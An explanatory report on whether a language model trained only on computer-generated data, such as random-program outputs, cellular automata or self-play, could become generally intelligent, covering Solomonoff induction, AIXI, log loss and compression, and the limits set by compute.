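# Whether a model trained only on synthetic data could reach general intelligence

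## The question and the terms it uses

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their abilities from text that people wrote. Developers collect this text, largely from the web, and train a model to predict each piece of it from what came before. A smaller line of research replaces some or all of that text with computer-generated data, usually called synthetic data. One reason is the limited supply of text. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, cite a forecast that text for training will be close to running out by 2028. Another is that many writers and artists object to AI companies training on their work, as Bloem (2025) notes in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*.

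The more basic question is whether a sufficiently powerful model could become generally intelligent if all of its training examples were generated by computation, and none was a record of anything people have said or done, or of anything in the physical world. "Sufficiently powerful" leaves open the size of the model and the length of training. The answer may well differ between a model with unlimited computing power and one that somebody could afford to train, so the two cases need separate treatment throughout.

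### Four things called synthetic data

In industry, "synthetic data" mostly means text written by a model that itself learned from human writing. For example, Microsoft's Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, trained partly on 50 types of synthetic dataset. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated them from "seeds" of human material, according to the forum post *Phi-4*. GPT-4o could write those datasets only because it had learned from people, so they are indirectly human data and do not count here. Text from such a model does not count even if no person ever produced its content. A commenter on the Phi-4 post imagined OpenAI's reasoning model o1 proving new mathematical lemmas and a later model training on the proofs. A proof checker could confirm all the proofs, and they might be excellent data, but they would not count because o1 learned its mathematics from human writing.

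Procedural data is the output of a program, either hand-written or drawn at random, with no trained model involved. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, use strings of balanced brackets such as ([]), lists of numbers followed by the same numbers in order, and a cellular automaton, which is a row of 0s and 1s where each cell's next value depends only on its own value and its two neighbours'. Lee and colleagues draw the automaton's rule at random. Each of their training sequences comes from a 12-by-12 grid whose cells have ten possible states and change according to a small neural network with random weights. Jiang and colleagues reserve "synthetic data" for the output of trained models and contrast it with procedural data, while Lee and colleagues apply "synthetic" to both.

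Random-program data is the kind of procedural data that matters most for the theory. To make it, a researcher draws whole programs at random and runs them on a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can run any program. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, were the first to train neural networks on such data. Random programs produce patterned output far more often than random typing does. Bloem explains why with the example of a monkey at a typewriter, which has to hit every character of Shakespeare correctly by luck, whereas a monkey at a computer only has to type a program that prints Shakespeare. Language has regularities that a program can exploit, so the program can be shorter than the plays and is more likely to be typed by chance.

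The fourth thing is the experience of an agent in a game or simulator. The agent acts, receives feedback on whether the action helped, and improves by trial and error, a method known as reinforcement learning. David Silver, one of its best-known advocates, left Google DeepMind to found the startup Ineffable Intelligence (Fortune, 2026). *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that trained on a vast set of computer-generated tasks in a three-dimensional world and could then adapt to an unfamiliar task within a handful of attempts. The method is called self-play when an agent plays against copies of itself or sets tasks for them. Unlike a fixed file of program outputs, an agent's experience depends on what the agent does.

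These kinds can mix. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) train two networks together. A generator proposes programs for a universal machine, and a learner predicts what the programs print. The generator is rewarded for programs that extend what the learner has recently been learning. A trained model helps write this data, but both networks start from random weights and train on no human data, so the data is not model-written text in the sense that disqualifies Phi-4.

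### Borderline cases

In this report, training is synthetic-only if no example in it is a recording of people or the physical world, or was produced by a model that learned from such recordings. This definition covers only the examples. Information about our world can also enter through the generator, so the strict question also requires deciding what the generator may contain.

The strict question allows the rules of a game such as chess. People invented chess, and human taste shaped it, but the rules fit on a page and contain no measurements and no record of anyone playing. The question more or less has to allow them, because people also chose the instruction set of every universal Turing machine, and a ban on all human choices would leave no experiment to discuss. The strict question excludes environments made from human software, because the software is itself a human record. Forethought's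 *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* lists among today's methods training environments in which an AI has to replicate programs that people built, and counts these as drawing on a human reservoir.

It also excludes simulators built from measured physics, though not those with invented physics. Developers of self-driving cars and robots train models in the first kind, whose code may include the strength of gravity, the friction of rubber on asphalt and the shapes of real objects. The computer calculates every frame, but the frames still depend on those measurements.

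The hardest case is a generator that researchers have tuned on real data. Lee and colleagues found that simpler automata prepare a model better for computer code, and more complex ones for mathematics and web text. Anyone who uses that finding to pick automata lets a little information about real text into the training data. Cowsik and colleagues never update their networks on natural data, but they chose learning rates, batch sizes and a few other settings by checking the learner's performance on web text and DNA, which they acknowledge as limited leakage. Strictly, this tuning breaks the rule, but the leak is tiny, because a single choice among a thousand settings can carry at most about ten bits of information about the test data. It seems reasonable to treat their experiment as synthetic-only, as long as the leak is noted.

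Many experiments fall outside the question because their models also train on human writing. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes a design in which a model trains first on synthetic data and then on a fixed amount of ordinary text. Lee and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both use this design. Such studies are still evidence about what procedural data can teach.

### Training and use

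The restriction applies only to training, the phase in which data change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A model trained without any human sentences may still receive a French grammar, a laboratory notebook or a camera feed as input once deployed. Cowsik and colleagues test their learner this way, freezing its weights and measuring how well it predicts text, images, speech, melodies and DNA. Further training on real data would violate the restriction, as in the second half of Bloem's experiments, where a model first trained on random data is then trained on real datasets.

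In-context learning is learning from the input while a model's weights stay fixed. Suppose a model has trained on flips from many thousands of coins, each with its own bias. After 70 heads and 30 tails from a new coin, a good predictor will infer the bias from those flips and put the chance of heads on the next one at about 70 per cent. Genewein and colleagues argue that training on many different sources forces a model to acquire this ability, because it has no advance information about which coin it will face and can predict well only by inferring the bias quickly.

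How much a deployed model can learn in this way depends partly on how much input it can process at once. Cowsik and colleagues' models could process at most 4,096 bytes, a page or two of English.

### Ability and knowledge

General intelligence has no widely accepted definition. A workable one for this question is the ability to learn roughly the range of new tasks that people can, about as well as a capable person, from the kinds of instructions, examples, or practice a person would need.

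The definition leaves out knowledge, meaning facts about this world, such as the French word for bread or the boiling point of water. A synthetic-only model could lack all of these and still be intelligent in the sense just given. Failing a history exam would therefore be weak evidence against its intelligence, unless the model had the textbook in its input.

Researchers in this area make a similar distinction. Lee and colleagues complain that ordinary text "entangles knowledge with reasoning". Cowsik and colleagues distinguish contingent information, which is specific to one world or dataset, from universal structure, such as copying, recursion and the nesting of parts within parts, which appears in many kinds of data. Some abilities need both knowledge and reasoning. Guessing what someone means by a vague request, for example, takes both reasoning and long familiarity with people. The more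 of human intelligence is mixed in this way, the more a definition that excludes knowledge favours the answer yes.

### Prediction, programs and complexity

The rest of the vocabulary comes from the mathematics of prediction. A next-symbol predictor reads a sequence and gives a probability to each symbol that might follow. After "abababa", it should give a high probability to "b". The symbols can be letters or bytes (the 256 values computers use to store text, images and sound).

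Log loss measures how good the predictions are. The loss for one symbol is minus the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability the predictor gave to the symbol that came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/8 gives 3 bits, and 1 gives 0. If a predictor gives the symbols of a short sequence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1, its total loss is 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 bits. Guessing uniformly among the 256 byte values gives a loss of 8 bits per byte, which Bloem uses as the chance level. Genewein and colleagues explain that a predictor whose total loss on a file is a million bits can be used to compress that file to about a million bits, so better prediction means better compression.

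A program is a list of instructions for a computer. The standard mathematical model of a program is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. An ordinary Turing machine does one job, but a universal Turing machine can simulate any other from a description of it. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) compare the simulated machine to a program and the universal machine to the computer that runs it.

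Cowsik and colleagues use a universal machine with eight basic instructions. One of the programs their generator found is `+[.++]`. The first plus sign raises a stored number from 0 to 1. The brackets mark a loop that repeats while the number is not zero. Inside the loop, the dot prints the number and the two plus signs add 2. The program prints 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on up to 255, then starts again at 1.

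The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very low K, because "print 01 half a million times" is a short program. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a K of about a million, since no program does much better than listing them. The first million binary digits of pi look just as random as the coin flips, but a short program computes them. The K of a data source is the length of the shortest program that generates data the same way the source does. No program can compute K for every object. K also depends on the choice of universal machine, although the values for any two machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits.

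### The argument in outline

The argument that synthetic data could be enough starts from the premise that a model that predicts nearly perfectly across all the kinds of data it might meet would be generally intelligent, or would need little more to become so.

The second step is a claim about what happens in the limit. Data generated by random programs eventually includes the output of every program. A network that minimises log loss on enough of this data should approach Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor that considers every program consistent with the data so far and gives shorter ones more weight. If some program could produce the data our world produces, the ideal predictor will learn to predict that data. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove a version of the claim in which program length, running time and the number of samples all grow without bound. They assume that the network can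 represent the ideal predictor and that training will find it, and they call these assumptions unrealistic.

One objection is that the training distribution may give too little weight to our world. An environment is any source of data that a predictor may face, and its prior weight is its share of the training distribution. Under random programs, that share is about 2^−K, where K is the environment's complexity in bits. An ideal predictor's total error in an environment is at most proportional to K. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider an imperfect network with an approximation gap of η bits, which is its excess log loss over the whole training distribution. They add a term proportional to η × 2^K to the error bound and prove that the error does grow that large in the worst case. With a gap of a thousandth of a bit and a K of only 30, η × 2^K is about a million.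 Averaged over the training distribution, the extra error is at most proportional to η, but our world may be very untypical of that distribution.

The other objection concerns compute. The limit claim allows any number of programs to run for any length of time, but an actual training run has to stop. An environment with a prior weight of 2^−K turns up about once in 2^K draws. Even if K is only 100 bits, which is less than 13 bytes, that is more than 10^30 programs.

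## Whether perfect prediction amounts to general intelligence

Versions of the argument's premise, that near-perfect prediction comes close to general intelligence, are common in AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques behind modern systems mostly harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. Marcus Hutter, a Google DeepMind researcher who has worked on ideal prediction since around 2000, went further in his episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying he sees no difference between compression, understanding and prediction.

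### Prediction and compression

A compressor turns a file into a shorter one from which a computer can rebuild the original exactly. Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, can turn any predictor into a compressor. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the share of the symbol that actually comes next, divides that share in the same way, and repeats this until the file ends.

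The earlier sequence had predicted probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1, and a total log loss of 3 bits. The first symbol leaves an interval of width 1/2, the second leaves a quarter of that, or 1/8, and the third leaves it unchanged. Naming an interval of width 1/8 takes about three binary digits, which matches the log loss. In general, the final width is the product of all the probabilities, so a symbol with probability p adds −log₂ p bits to the compressed file. A decoder with the same predictor repeats the divisions to recover the symbols. According to *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026), the method wastes only a couple of bits in total over a long sequence.

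An ordinary compressor such as gzip can also be converted into a predictor. One appends each candidate symbol to the text so far and measures how much longer the compressed file becomes. A symbol that adds k bits gets a probability of about 2^−k.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) measured how far this skill extends beyond a model's training data. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind language model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the patches to 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, designed for sound, compressed the speech to 30.3 per cent. These figures exclude the size of the model, which would far outweigh the savings on the one-gigabyte files in the test. When the model's weights are counted, a gigabyte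 of Wikipedia compressed with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 takes up about 14 gigabytes.

A far smaller network in the same study, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed Wikipedia to 17 per cent of its original size but more than doubled the size of the photographs and the speech. Skill at predicting one source can be harmful on another, so the premise needs a predictor that does well on many sources. No predictor can do well on all possible files, because there are too few short files for every longer file to have its own compressed version. At best, a predictor can find whatever pattern a file has.

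### The ideal predictor

Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s what it would mean to find every pattern that a program can produce. His method gives a sequence x the probability

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p whose output starts with x.

Lengths are in bits, and the sum leaves out programs with useless bits on the end. The chance of typing p by flipping a coin for each bit is 2^(−length(p)), so M(x) is the chance that a universal Turing machine fed with coin flips will print output that begins with x. The method predicts by comparing M for each possible continuation of the sequence. Suppose the data so far are 0101010 and, for simplicity, only two programs fit. A 10-bit program alternates forever and prints 1 next, while a 20-bit program breaks the pattern and prints 0. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight of the longer, so the predicted probability of a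 1 is 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 per cent.

Suppose the data come from a source of complexity K. The sum that defines M includes that source with a weight of about 2^−K, so M(x) is never much less than 2^−K times the probability that the source gives to x. Taking logarithms shows that the ideal predictor's total log loss is at most about K bits higher than that of someone who knew the source from the start, however long the sequence is.

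Solomonoff's own version of the guarantee limits the expected total squared error. The error at each step is the difference between the predicted probability of the next symbol and its true probability under the source. Over an endless sequence, the squared errors are expected to add up to at most K × ln 2, or about 0.69K, plus a constant that depends on the universal machine. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* recounts that Solomonoff proved this fourteen years after publishing the method. If K is 1,000 bits, the limit is about 693, ignoring the constant. On average, then, at most about 69,000 predictions will be off by more than 0.1, even if the sequence runs to trillions of symbols.

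The guarantee holds for any computable source, including a random one such as a biased coin. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* argues that this covers essentially every environment science has described, because a computer can follow the rules of physical theories, given random numbers where quantum mechanics requires them.

Another bound in the *Treatise* is relevant to what a model can learn after training. When a predictor has already seen some data, the bound on its remaining errors depends on the complexity of the source given those data, which can be far smaller than K. Suppose a source repeats one intricate picture whose shortest description is a million bits. The original bound allows errors in proportion to a million. But after the predictor has seen the picture once, the rest of the sequence is only copies, so it makes very few further errors. Similarly, an ideal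 predictor that started with no facts about our world could learn much of what it lacked by reading about it.

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, so it serves as a standard and not as a working method.

### From predicting to acting

Even an ideal predictor has no preferences, so it can give the probability of rain without determining whether to carry an umbrella. The *Treatise* uses a medical example to show how a forecast becomes a decision. A test puts a patient's chance of cancer at 10 per cent. Failing to treat cancer has a loss of 1, and treating a healthy patient has a loss of 0.01. Treatment has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.1, so the doctor should treat the patient for cancer even though the patient probably does not have it. This decision requires the losses and a comparison of the options, as well as the forecast.

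Most decisions, unlike the doctor's in the medical example, affect what the decision-maker will observe later. Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as the ideal agent for this wider case. At each step, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every program that could be its environment, keeps those that fit everything it has done and seen, and weights them by 2^(−length), as Solomonoff did. It then examines every possible plan for responding to whatever might happen up to some horizon. For each plan, it multiplies the reward each program would give by that program's weight and adds up the results. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest total, sees what happens, and repeats the calculation.

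AIXI is thus Solomonoff's predictor plus a goal and a search over actions. The goal can be short. The search is simple to describe but takes a lot of computation, since an agent with 10 possible actions has 10^20 sequences of 20 actions to compare, before allowing for what it might observe along the way. Hutter also separates prediction from action. In the same interview, he called science an endeavour of compression, except for the design of experiments, which he counts as decision-making.

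Adding action also weakens the guarantee. A predictor sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed correctly, so its mistakes get corrected, but an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it took. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen universal machine can give AIXI a prior under which any departure from some arbitrary routine almost certainly leads to disaster. AIXI then never departs from the routine, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the prior. AIXI therefore has no equivalent of Solomonoff's bound that holds in every computable environment.

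Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Hutter turned the same ideas into a measure of intelligence in 2007. An agent's score is the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^−K times the agent's expected reward there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction, so under this definition an ideal predictor with a goal and a search is as intelligent as anything can be.

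The measure weights environments the same way random-program data does, so an environment with a K of 50 bits contributes less than a quadrillionth to the score. An agent could therefore fail in every world as complicated as ours and still score almost perfectly. AIXI itself would at least try to learn such worlds, but a high score for an approximation of AIXI would be very weak evidence that it could do what people do.

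### What a perfect predictor of text would do

Before anyone trained networks on random programs, people in AI had a similar argument about ordinary text. Optimists held that text prediction alone could scale to superintelligence, or intelligence far beyond any person's. They reasoned that text records the processes that produced it. To predict what follows "5 + 4 =", a model has to add. To predict a paper's results section from its methods section, it has to work out how the experiment would go. The internet also holds measurements, log files and databases, which record the world more directly than essays do. A model that kept lowering its loss on all of this would have to learn about the people and the world behind the text, and could end up with more knowledge than any single author.

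Sceptics reply that training on web text only teaches a model to match the distribution of web text. Nobody on the web writes like a superintelligence, so a perfect predictor of the web will not either. It may even write less like one than an imperfect predictor does. Children who have learned the rule for the past tense say "goed" until further learning removes the error, and a half-trained model might likewise generalise usefully beyond its data, then stop as it fits the data better. Training a chatbot to answer questions makes the model predict what a helpful answerer would write, but that character is not omniscient. The sceptics add that the text may not be enough to identify its causes. Many different accounts of human psychology might fit everything that people have written, and a perfect predictor would have to divide its probability among them.

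Suppose someone gives a perfect predictor of human text the prompt "Here is a complete and correct proof of", followed by the name of a famous unsolved conjecture. Most people who write texts that begin this way are amateurs whose proofs contain a mistake, and some are joking. The best prediction is therefore a plausible proof with a mistake in it. A predictor that assigned a higher probability to a correct proof would have a higher log loss, because correct proofs hardly ever follow those words. The sceptics are right about this prompt, and a larger model would not change the result.

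Instead of the English sentence, the prompt could be a log from a proof checker, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid. The log shows that the checker accepted a file, and the first lines of the file follow. Nearly all texts of this form contain a valid proof, so a perfect predictor has to put much of its probability on valid proofs, which requires the ability to find them. If the conjecture is known to be open, the predictor may assign a higher probability to a forged log than to a real one. But the user can generate many continuations and run the checker on each. If one in a thousand is a valid proof, 3,000 attempts have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one.

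Low enough loss on human text can require skills that no author of the text had, but the predictor will use those skills only where they help it predict the text. The optimists therefore have a good case about ability, and the sceptics have one about behaviour. Developers use reinforcement learning to narrow the gap between what a model can do and what it does, rewarding it for answers that pass some check. Sceptics can accept this, but they argue that it works only for what people or programs can reliably judge. In mathematics, that includes nearly everything that can be written as a formal proof.

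### When the source is random programs

Random programs have no human authors, so the worry that a model will only imitate people does not apply. A perfect predictor would still reproduce its data source, but the source includes everything a program can do. One such program lists statements in a formal language, searches for the shortest proof of each, and prints each statement it can prove, followed by the proof. It needs only the rules of logic, a checker and a loop, so it is fairly short. A perfect predictor that recognised this program from its output would have to predict each proof before the program printed it, including proofs that no mathematician has found.

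The difficulty now is asking for the proof, because a predictor trained only on the output of programs can't interpret "Here is a complete and correct proof of". The user would have to give it examples, perhaps several hundred formal statements, each followed by its shortest proof, and then the open conjecture. An ideal predictor would weigh all the programs that might have printed this input. A program that stores the examples has to be about as long as the compressed examples, so with enough of them it becomes longer than a program that searches for proofs, and gets less weight. The predicted continuation is then a valid proof of the conjecture, if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and the predicted output ends with the conjecture.

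Solomonoff's bound does not quite guarantee this result. It limits the sum of all errors, and one of those errors could fall on the open conjecture. For example, a program might search for proofs of the first 300 statements and print nonsense after that. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, this program has about a millionth of the weight of the program that keeps searching for proofs. A weight that small would barely affect an ideal predictor, but the same is not guaranteed for a trained network, which only approximates the ideal.

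Proof search is also an unusually easy case, because a few rules define exactly what counts as a correct answer. To get advice about a lease, a user would first have to teach the model a human language, some law and a fair amount of information about landlords, all through its input. An ideal predictor could learn this from a large enough library, but not from a few hundred tidy examples.

### How perfect the predictor has to be

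Perfect prediction sometimes requires far more computation than it appears to. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any file into a string of 256 bits called its hash. A computer can calculate the hash almost instantly, but nobody knows a much better way to recover an input from its hash than trying inputs until one matches.

If a source prints a secret of 64 random bits followed by the secret's 256-bit hash, any predictor incurs an expected log loss of at least 64 bits on the secret. The hash need not add any loss, because a predictor that has the hash function can calculate it from the secret. If the source prints the hash first, the output holds the same information, and the ideal predictor's total loss is still 64 bits. But to achieve that, the predictor has to find which secrets fit the part of the hash printed so far, which could mean trying all 2^64 of them, about 18 billion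 billion. A predictor that cannot do this predicts the hash no better than coin flips, so it incurs 256 bits of loss on the hash and 64 more on the secret, for a total of 320.

Random programs include sources of this kind, and so does the web, where people post hashes beside the passwords or files that produced them. Failing to invert SHA-256 does not make a person unintelligent, so perfect prediction requires abilities that general intelligence does not. No real model will predict perfectly, and the practical question is how close to perfect a model must come to be generally intelligent.

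Average log loss is a poor measure of whether a model's predictions amount to general intelligence. Suppose a transcript of a million bits leads up to one yes-or-no decision that takes real insight. If a model predicts everything else as well as possible but guesses at the decision, its total loss is only one bit higher than that of a model with the insight, a difference of a millionth of a bit per bit of transcript. An engineer watching the average would hardly notice, even though the insight may be the whole reason for wanting the model.

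Measurements on current models also suggest that prediction is only part of ability. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared reasoning models whose weights anyone can download at equal perplexity, which is log loss on a different scale. Their scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose over time, at an estimated 52 per cent of the rate for the best such models (confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). The likely cause is better training after the prediction stage. This fits the view that developers have to add something to a predictor to get a capable system, but the added training also brings in new data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of adding a goal and a search.

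Models can still get better at prediction. OpenAI has published the log loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. From these figures, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The earlier models were therefore not close to the lowest possible loss on that sample, whatever it is.

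### Why a general agent has to predict

Even if prediction needs additions before it yields an agent, an agent may still need prediction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, an agent cannot handle a wide range of long tasks by learning good habits without also learning to predict its environment. Their result challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour could arise without any internal representation of it.

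The proof applies to an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules. The agent sees the full current state, can get from any state to any other, and always makes the same choice in the same situation. For every goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate. The proof does not depend on how the agent works internally.

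Given such an agent, an outsider can recover the rules of the environment just by offering it choices. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability P. Ask the agent to press it n times, and let it decide whether to aim for the door opening at most r times or more than r times. A competent agent picks the likelier option, and the value of r at which its choice switches gives away P. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in an estimate of this kind is at most

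√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 1/2 and a failure rate of 10 per cent, P can be estimated to within about 0.075 from the behaviour of an agent that can handle goals of 101 steps. For goals of 10,001 steps, the error is at most 0.0075. The behaviour of an agent that succeeds at long tasks must therefore encode an accurate model of what its actions do.

They also tested agents that violate the theorem's assumptions, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover any of them. The models recovered from them were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

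The theorem has limits. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without a recoverable model. Agents may also lack information about rare events. Even if an outsider can extract a model from an agent's choices, the agent may not use that model to plan. The original proof covers only environments that the agent sees in full, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random.

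The theorem concerns new goals in a familiar environment, which is a more serious limit for synthetic-only training. An agent trained in an invented world must have a model of that world, but the invented world may not resemble ours. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one, because the agent has to know what causes what.

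The premise therefore holds for an ideal predictor of all computable sources, provided that somebody adds a goal and a search and can convey the task through the input. Such an agent would meet any reasonable definition of general intelligence, and the theorem makes it unlikely that a general agent could work without a predictor. The premise does not hold for a model that is only excellent on average over its training data, because a useful model must predict well in our world, which may be a tiny part of that data.

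## Why random programs would suffice with unlimited compute

Solomonoff's ideal predictor needs no training because its definition already covers every program, but a neural network has to learn from examples. Grau-Moya and colleagues argue that random programs could supply all the examples a network needs. Li and Teng give a compact version of the argument, which has four steps.

1. Feed random bits to a universal Turing machine. Every finite program has some chance of turning up in the input, so every computable sequence has some chance of appearing in the output.
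2. Train a network to minimise log loss on a very large sample of these outputs. The network with the lowest possible loss predicts as a Bayesian mixture of the sources would. In other words, it averages the predictions of all the programs, giving more weight to programs that come up often and that fit the data so far.
3. A program comes up with probability 2^(−length), so this mixture is Solomonoff's M.
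4. Solomonoff's bound therefore applies to the network. When it reads data from any computable world, its predictions converge on the correct ones, and its total error is finite.

The first step covers random sources as well as fixed sequences. Bloem describes a universal machine whose first input bits select a smaller machine and whose later bits are that machine's input. If the smaller machine simulates a biased coin, the later bits determine the result of each flip.

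Li and Teng prove the second step by splitting a predictor's expected log loss into two parts. One is the entropy of the training data, the loss that remains even for a predictor that knows the exact probability of every sequence. The other is the approximation gap, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if the predictor's probabilities match those of the training data exactly. A network that minimizes the loss must therefore give each sequence its probability in the training data. Since each training sequence comes from drawing a program and running it, those probabilities are the mixture's, and the network matches them without anyone building Bayes's rule into it.

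### An example with three programs

Suppose a machine has only three programs.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| repeat 0 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 000000… |
| repeat 01 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 010101… |
| repeat 011 | 4 bits | 1/16 | 011011… |

The weights add up to 7/16. The remaining coin flips don't encode a program, so the researcher discards them. Out of 7,000 usable samples, about 4,000 will come from "repeat 0", 2,000 from "repeat 01" and 1,000 from "repeat 011".

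Every output begins with 0, so the first symbol rules nothing out. Only "repeat 0" prints another 0 next. The chance of a 0 is its weight divided by the total:

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16) = (4/16) / (7/16) = 4/7.

If the next symbol is a 1, "repeat 0" drops out. Of the two programs left, "repeat 01" prints 0 next and "repeat 011" prints 1. After 01, the chance of a 0 is therefore

(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/16) = (2/16) / (3/16) = 2/3.

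After 010 only "repeat 01" fits, and the next symbol is certain to be 1.

A network can learn these numbers without seeing the programs. Suppose it gives probability q to a second 0. In the training data a 0 follows in four cases out of seven, so the average loss on that symbol is (4/7) × −log₂ q + (3/7) × −log₂(1 − q). This is 1 bit if q is 1/2 and about 1.51 bits if q is 0.9. The loss is lowest, at about 0.985 bits, when q is 4/7.

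When the trained network receives a new sequence from "repeat 011", it gives the second symbol a probability of 3/7, a loss of 1.22 bits, and the third a probability of 1/3, a loss of 1.58 bits. It predicts every later symbol perfectly. The total loss is 2.81 bits, or −log₂(1/7), where 1/7 is that program's share of the training data. The network has identified the program from three symbols without any change to its weights, which is a simple example of in-context learning.

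### Three infinities

A real universal machine has infinitely many programs. Some of them run forever, and some print without end. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that these three infinities prevent anyone from using M directly, so they put a limit on each. Programs may have at most L bits, run for at most s steps and print at most n symbols. The limited version of M is

M_{s,L,n}(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over programs p of at most L bits whose output starts with x within s steps,

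for sequences x of up to n symbols. Drawing samples from it takes a finite amount of computation.

They then prove that the samples can be used to approximate M. As the number of samples grows, the share that begins with x approaches M_{s,L,n}(x), by the law of large numbers. As the limits grow, M_{s,L,n}(x) rises towards M(x) without exceeding it, because looser limits can only add programs to the sum. The limits can rise during a single training run, with each new sample allowed a longer program and more running time than the last. The network's input length must also grow if the network is to handle ever longer sequences.

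Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another, so M's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, while a network's always add up to 1. Suppose the three-program machine gains a fourth program, 3 bits long, that prints a single 0 and then nothing more. After a 0, M now gives 4/9 to another 0 and 3/9 to a 1, and the remaining 2/9 is the probability that no further symbol is printed. Rescaling the first two probabilities to add up to 1 gives 4/7 and 3/7 again. Grau-Moya and colleagues get the same effect in training by filling out short outputs with arbitrary symbols and ignoring the loss on those symbols. They prove that the network then converges on the rescaled M, which keeps Solomonoff's guarantee.

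This does not establish how large the limits have to be. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print its first symbol on the next one, and no general method can determine which of these programs will eventually print something. A procedure that calculated how close M_{s,L,n} is to M could also be used to compute M, which is impossible. So although the limit exists, even a developer with an enormous budget could not check how close a training run had come to it.

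Bloem reaches a similar result using random neural networks instead of a programming language. His generator passes random bits through a network with random weights, then passes the output through another, and so on. He shows that, with a suitable kind of recurrent network, the results approach a universal distribution as the number of passes and the permitted sequence length grow.

### Choosing which programs to run

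Grau-Moya and colleagues drew random programs from BrainPhoque, a language with seven basic instructions that they built for the purpose. Only about 0.02 per cent of uniformly drawn programs produced output they considered interesting. They discarded the rest and fitted a simple statistical model to the interesting ones. In this model, the probability of each instruction depends on the two before it. Drawing programs from the model raised the interesting share to 2.5 per cent, which they report as a 137-fold improvement. The instruction that prints a symbol became almost twice as common, and pairs that cancel out, such as a plus followed by a minus, nearly disappeared.

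Their Theorem 9 shows that a skewed draw still covers everything, under mild conditions. The distribution Q that the program's bits come from must be computable and must give every finite string of bits a positive probability. The probability of a string must also shrink towards zero as the string gets longer. Running programs drawn from Q on a universal machine U then gives exactly the same distribution of outputs as feeding fair coin flips to some other universal machine V.

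The proof uses arithmetic coding in reverse, with a decoder that turns fair coin flips into bits distributed according to Q. Let V be the machine that decodes its input and runs U on the result. Feeding fair flips to V then gives the same distribution of outputs as feeding bits drawn from Q to U, and the rest of the proof shows that V can be made universal. The condition about shrinking probabilities ensures that later flips keep affecting the decoded bits. If one endless string had positive probability, a whole block of coin-flip sequences would decode to it, and later flips in that block would have no effect.

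Q also has to be a proper probability distribution. Grau-Moya and colleagues give the example of weighting programs by 4^(−length), which loses half the probability with every extra bit. For fair coin flips, where the right prediction is always 1/2, the resulting predictor's estimate keeps dropping below 1/3, however much data it has seen.

Skewing can still loosen the bound on loss. If a program q prints some endless sequence, the total log loss on that sequence is at most −log₂ Q(q). Making q a thousand times likelier lowers this bound by about 10 bits, and making it a thousand times rarer raises it by about 10. The choice of universal machine matters in the same way, and Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a sufficiently poor choice can make the error bounds arbitrarily large. For example, a machine might print only zeros unless its program begins with a particular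 string of a million bits. It would still be universal, but the bound for any sequence other than all zeros would be a million bits higher.

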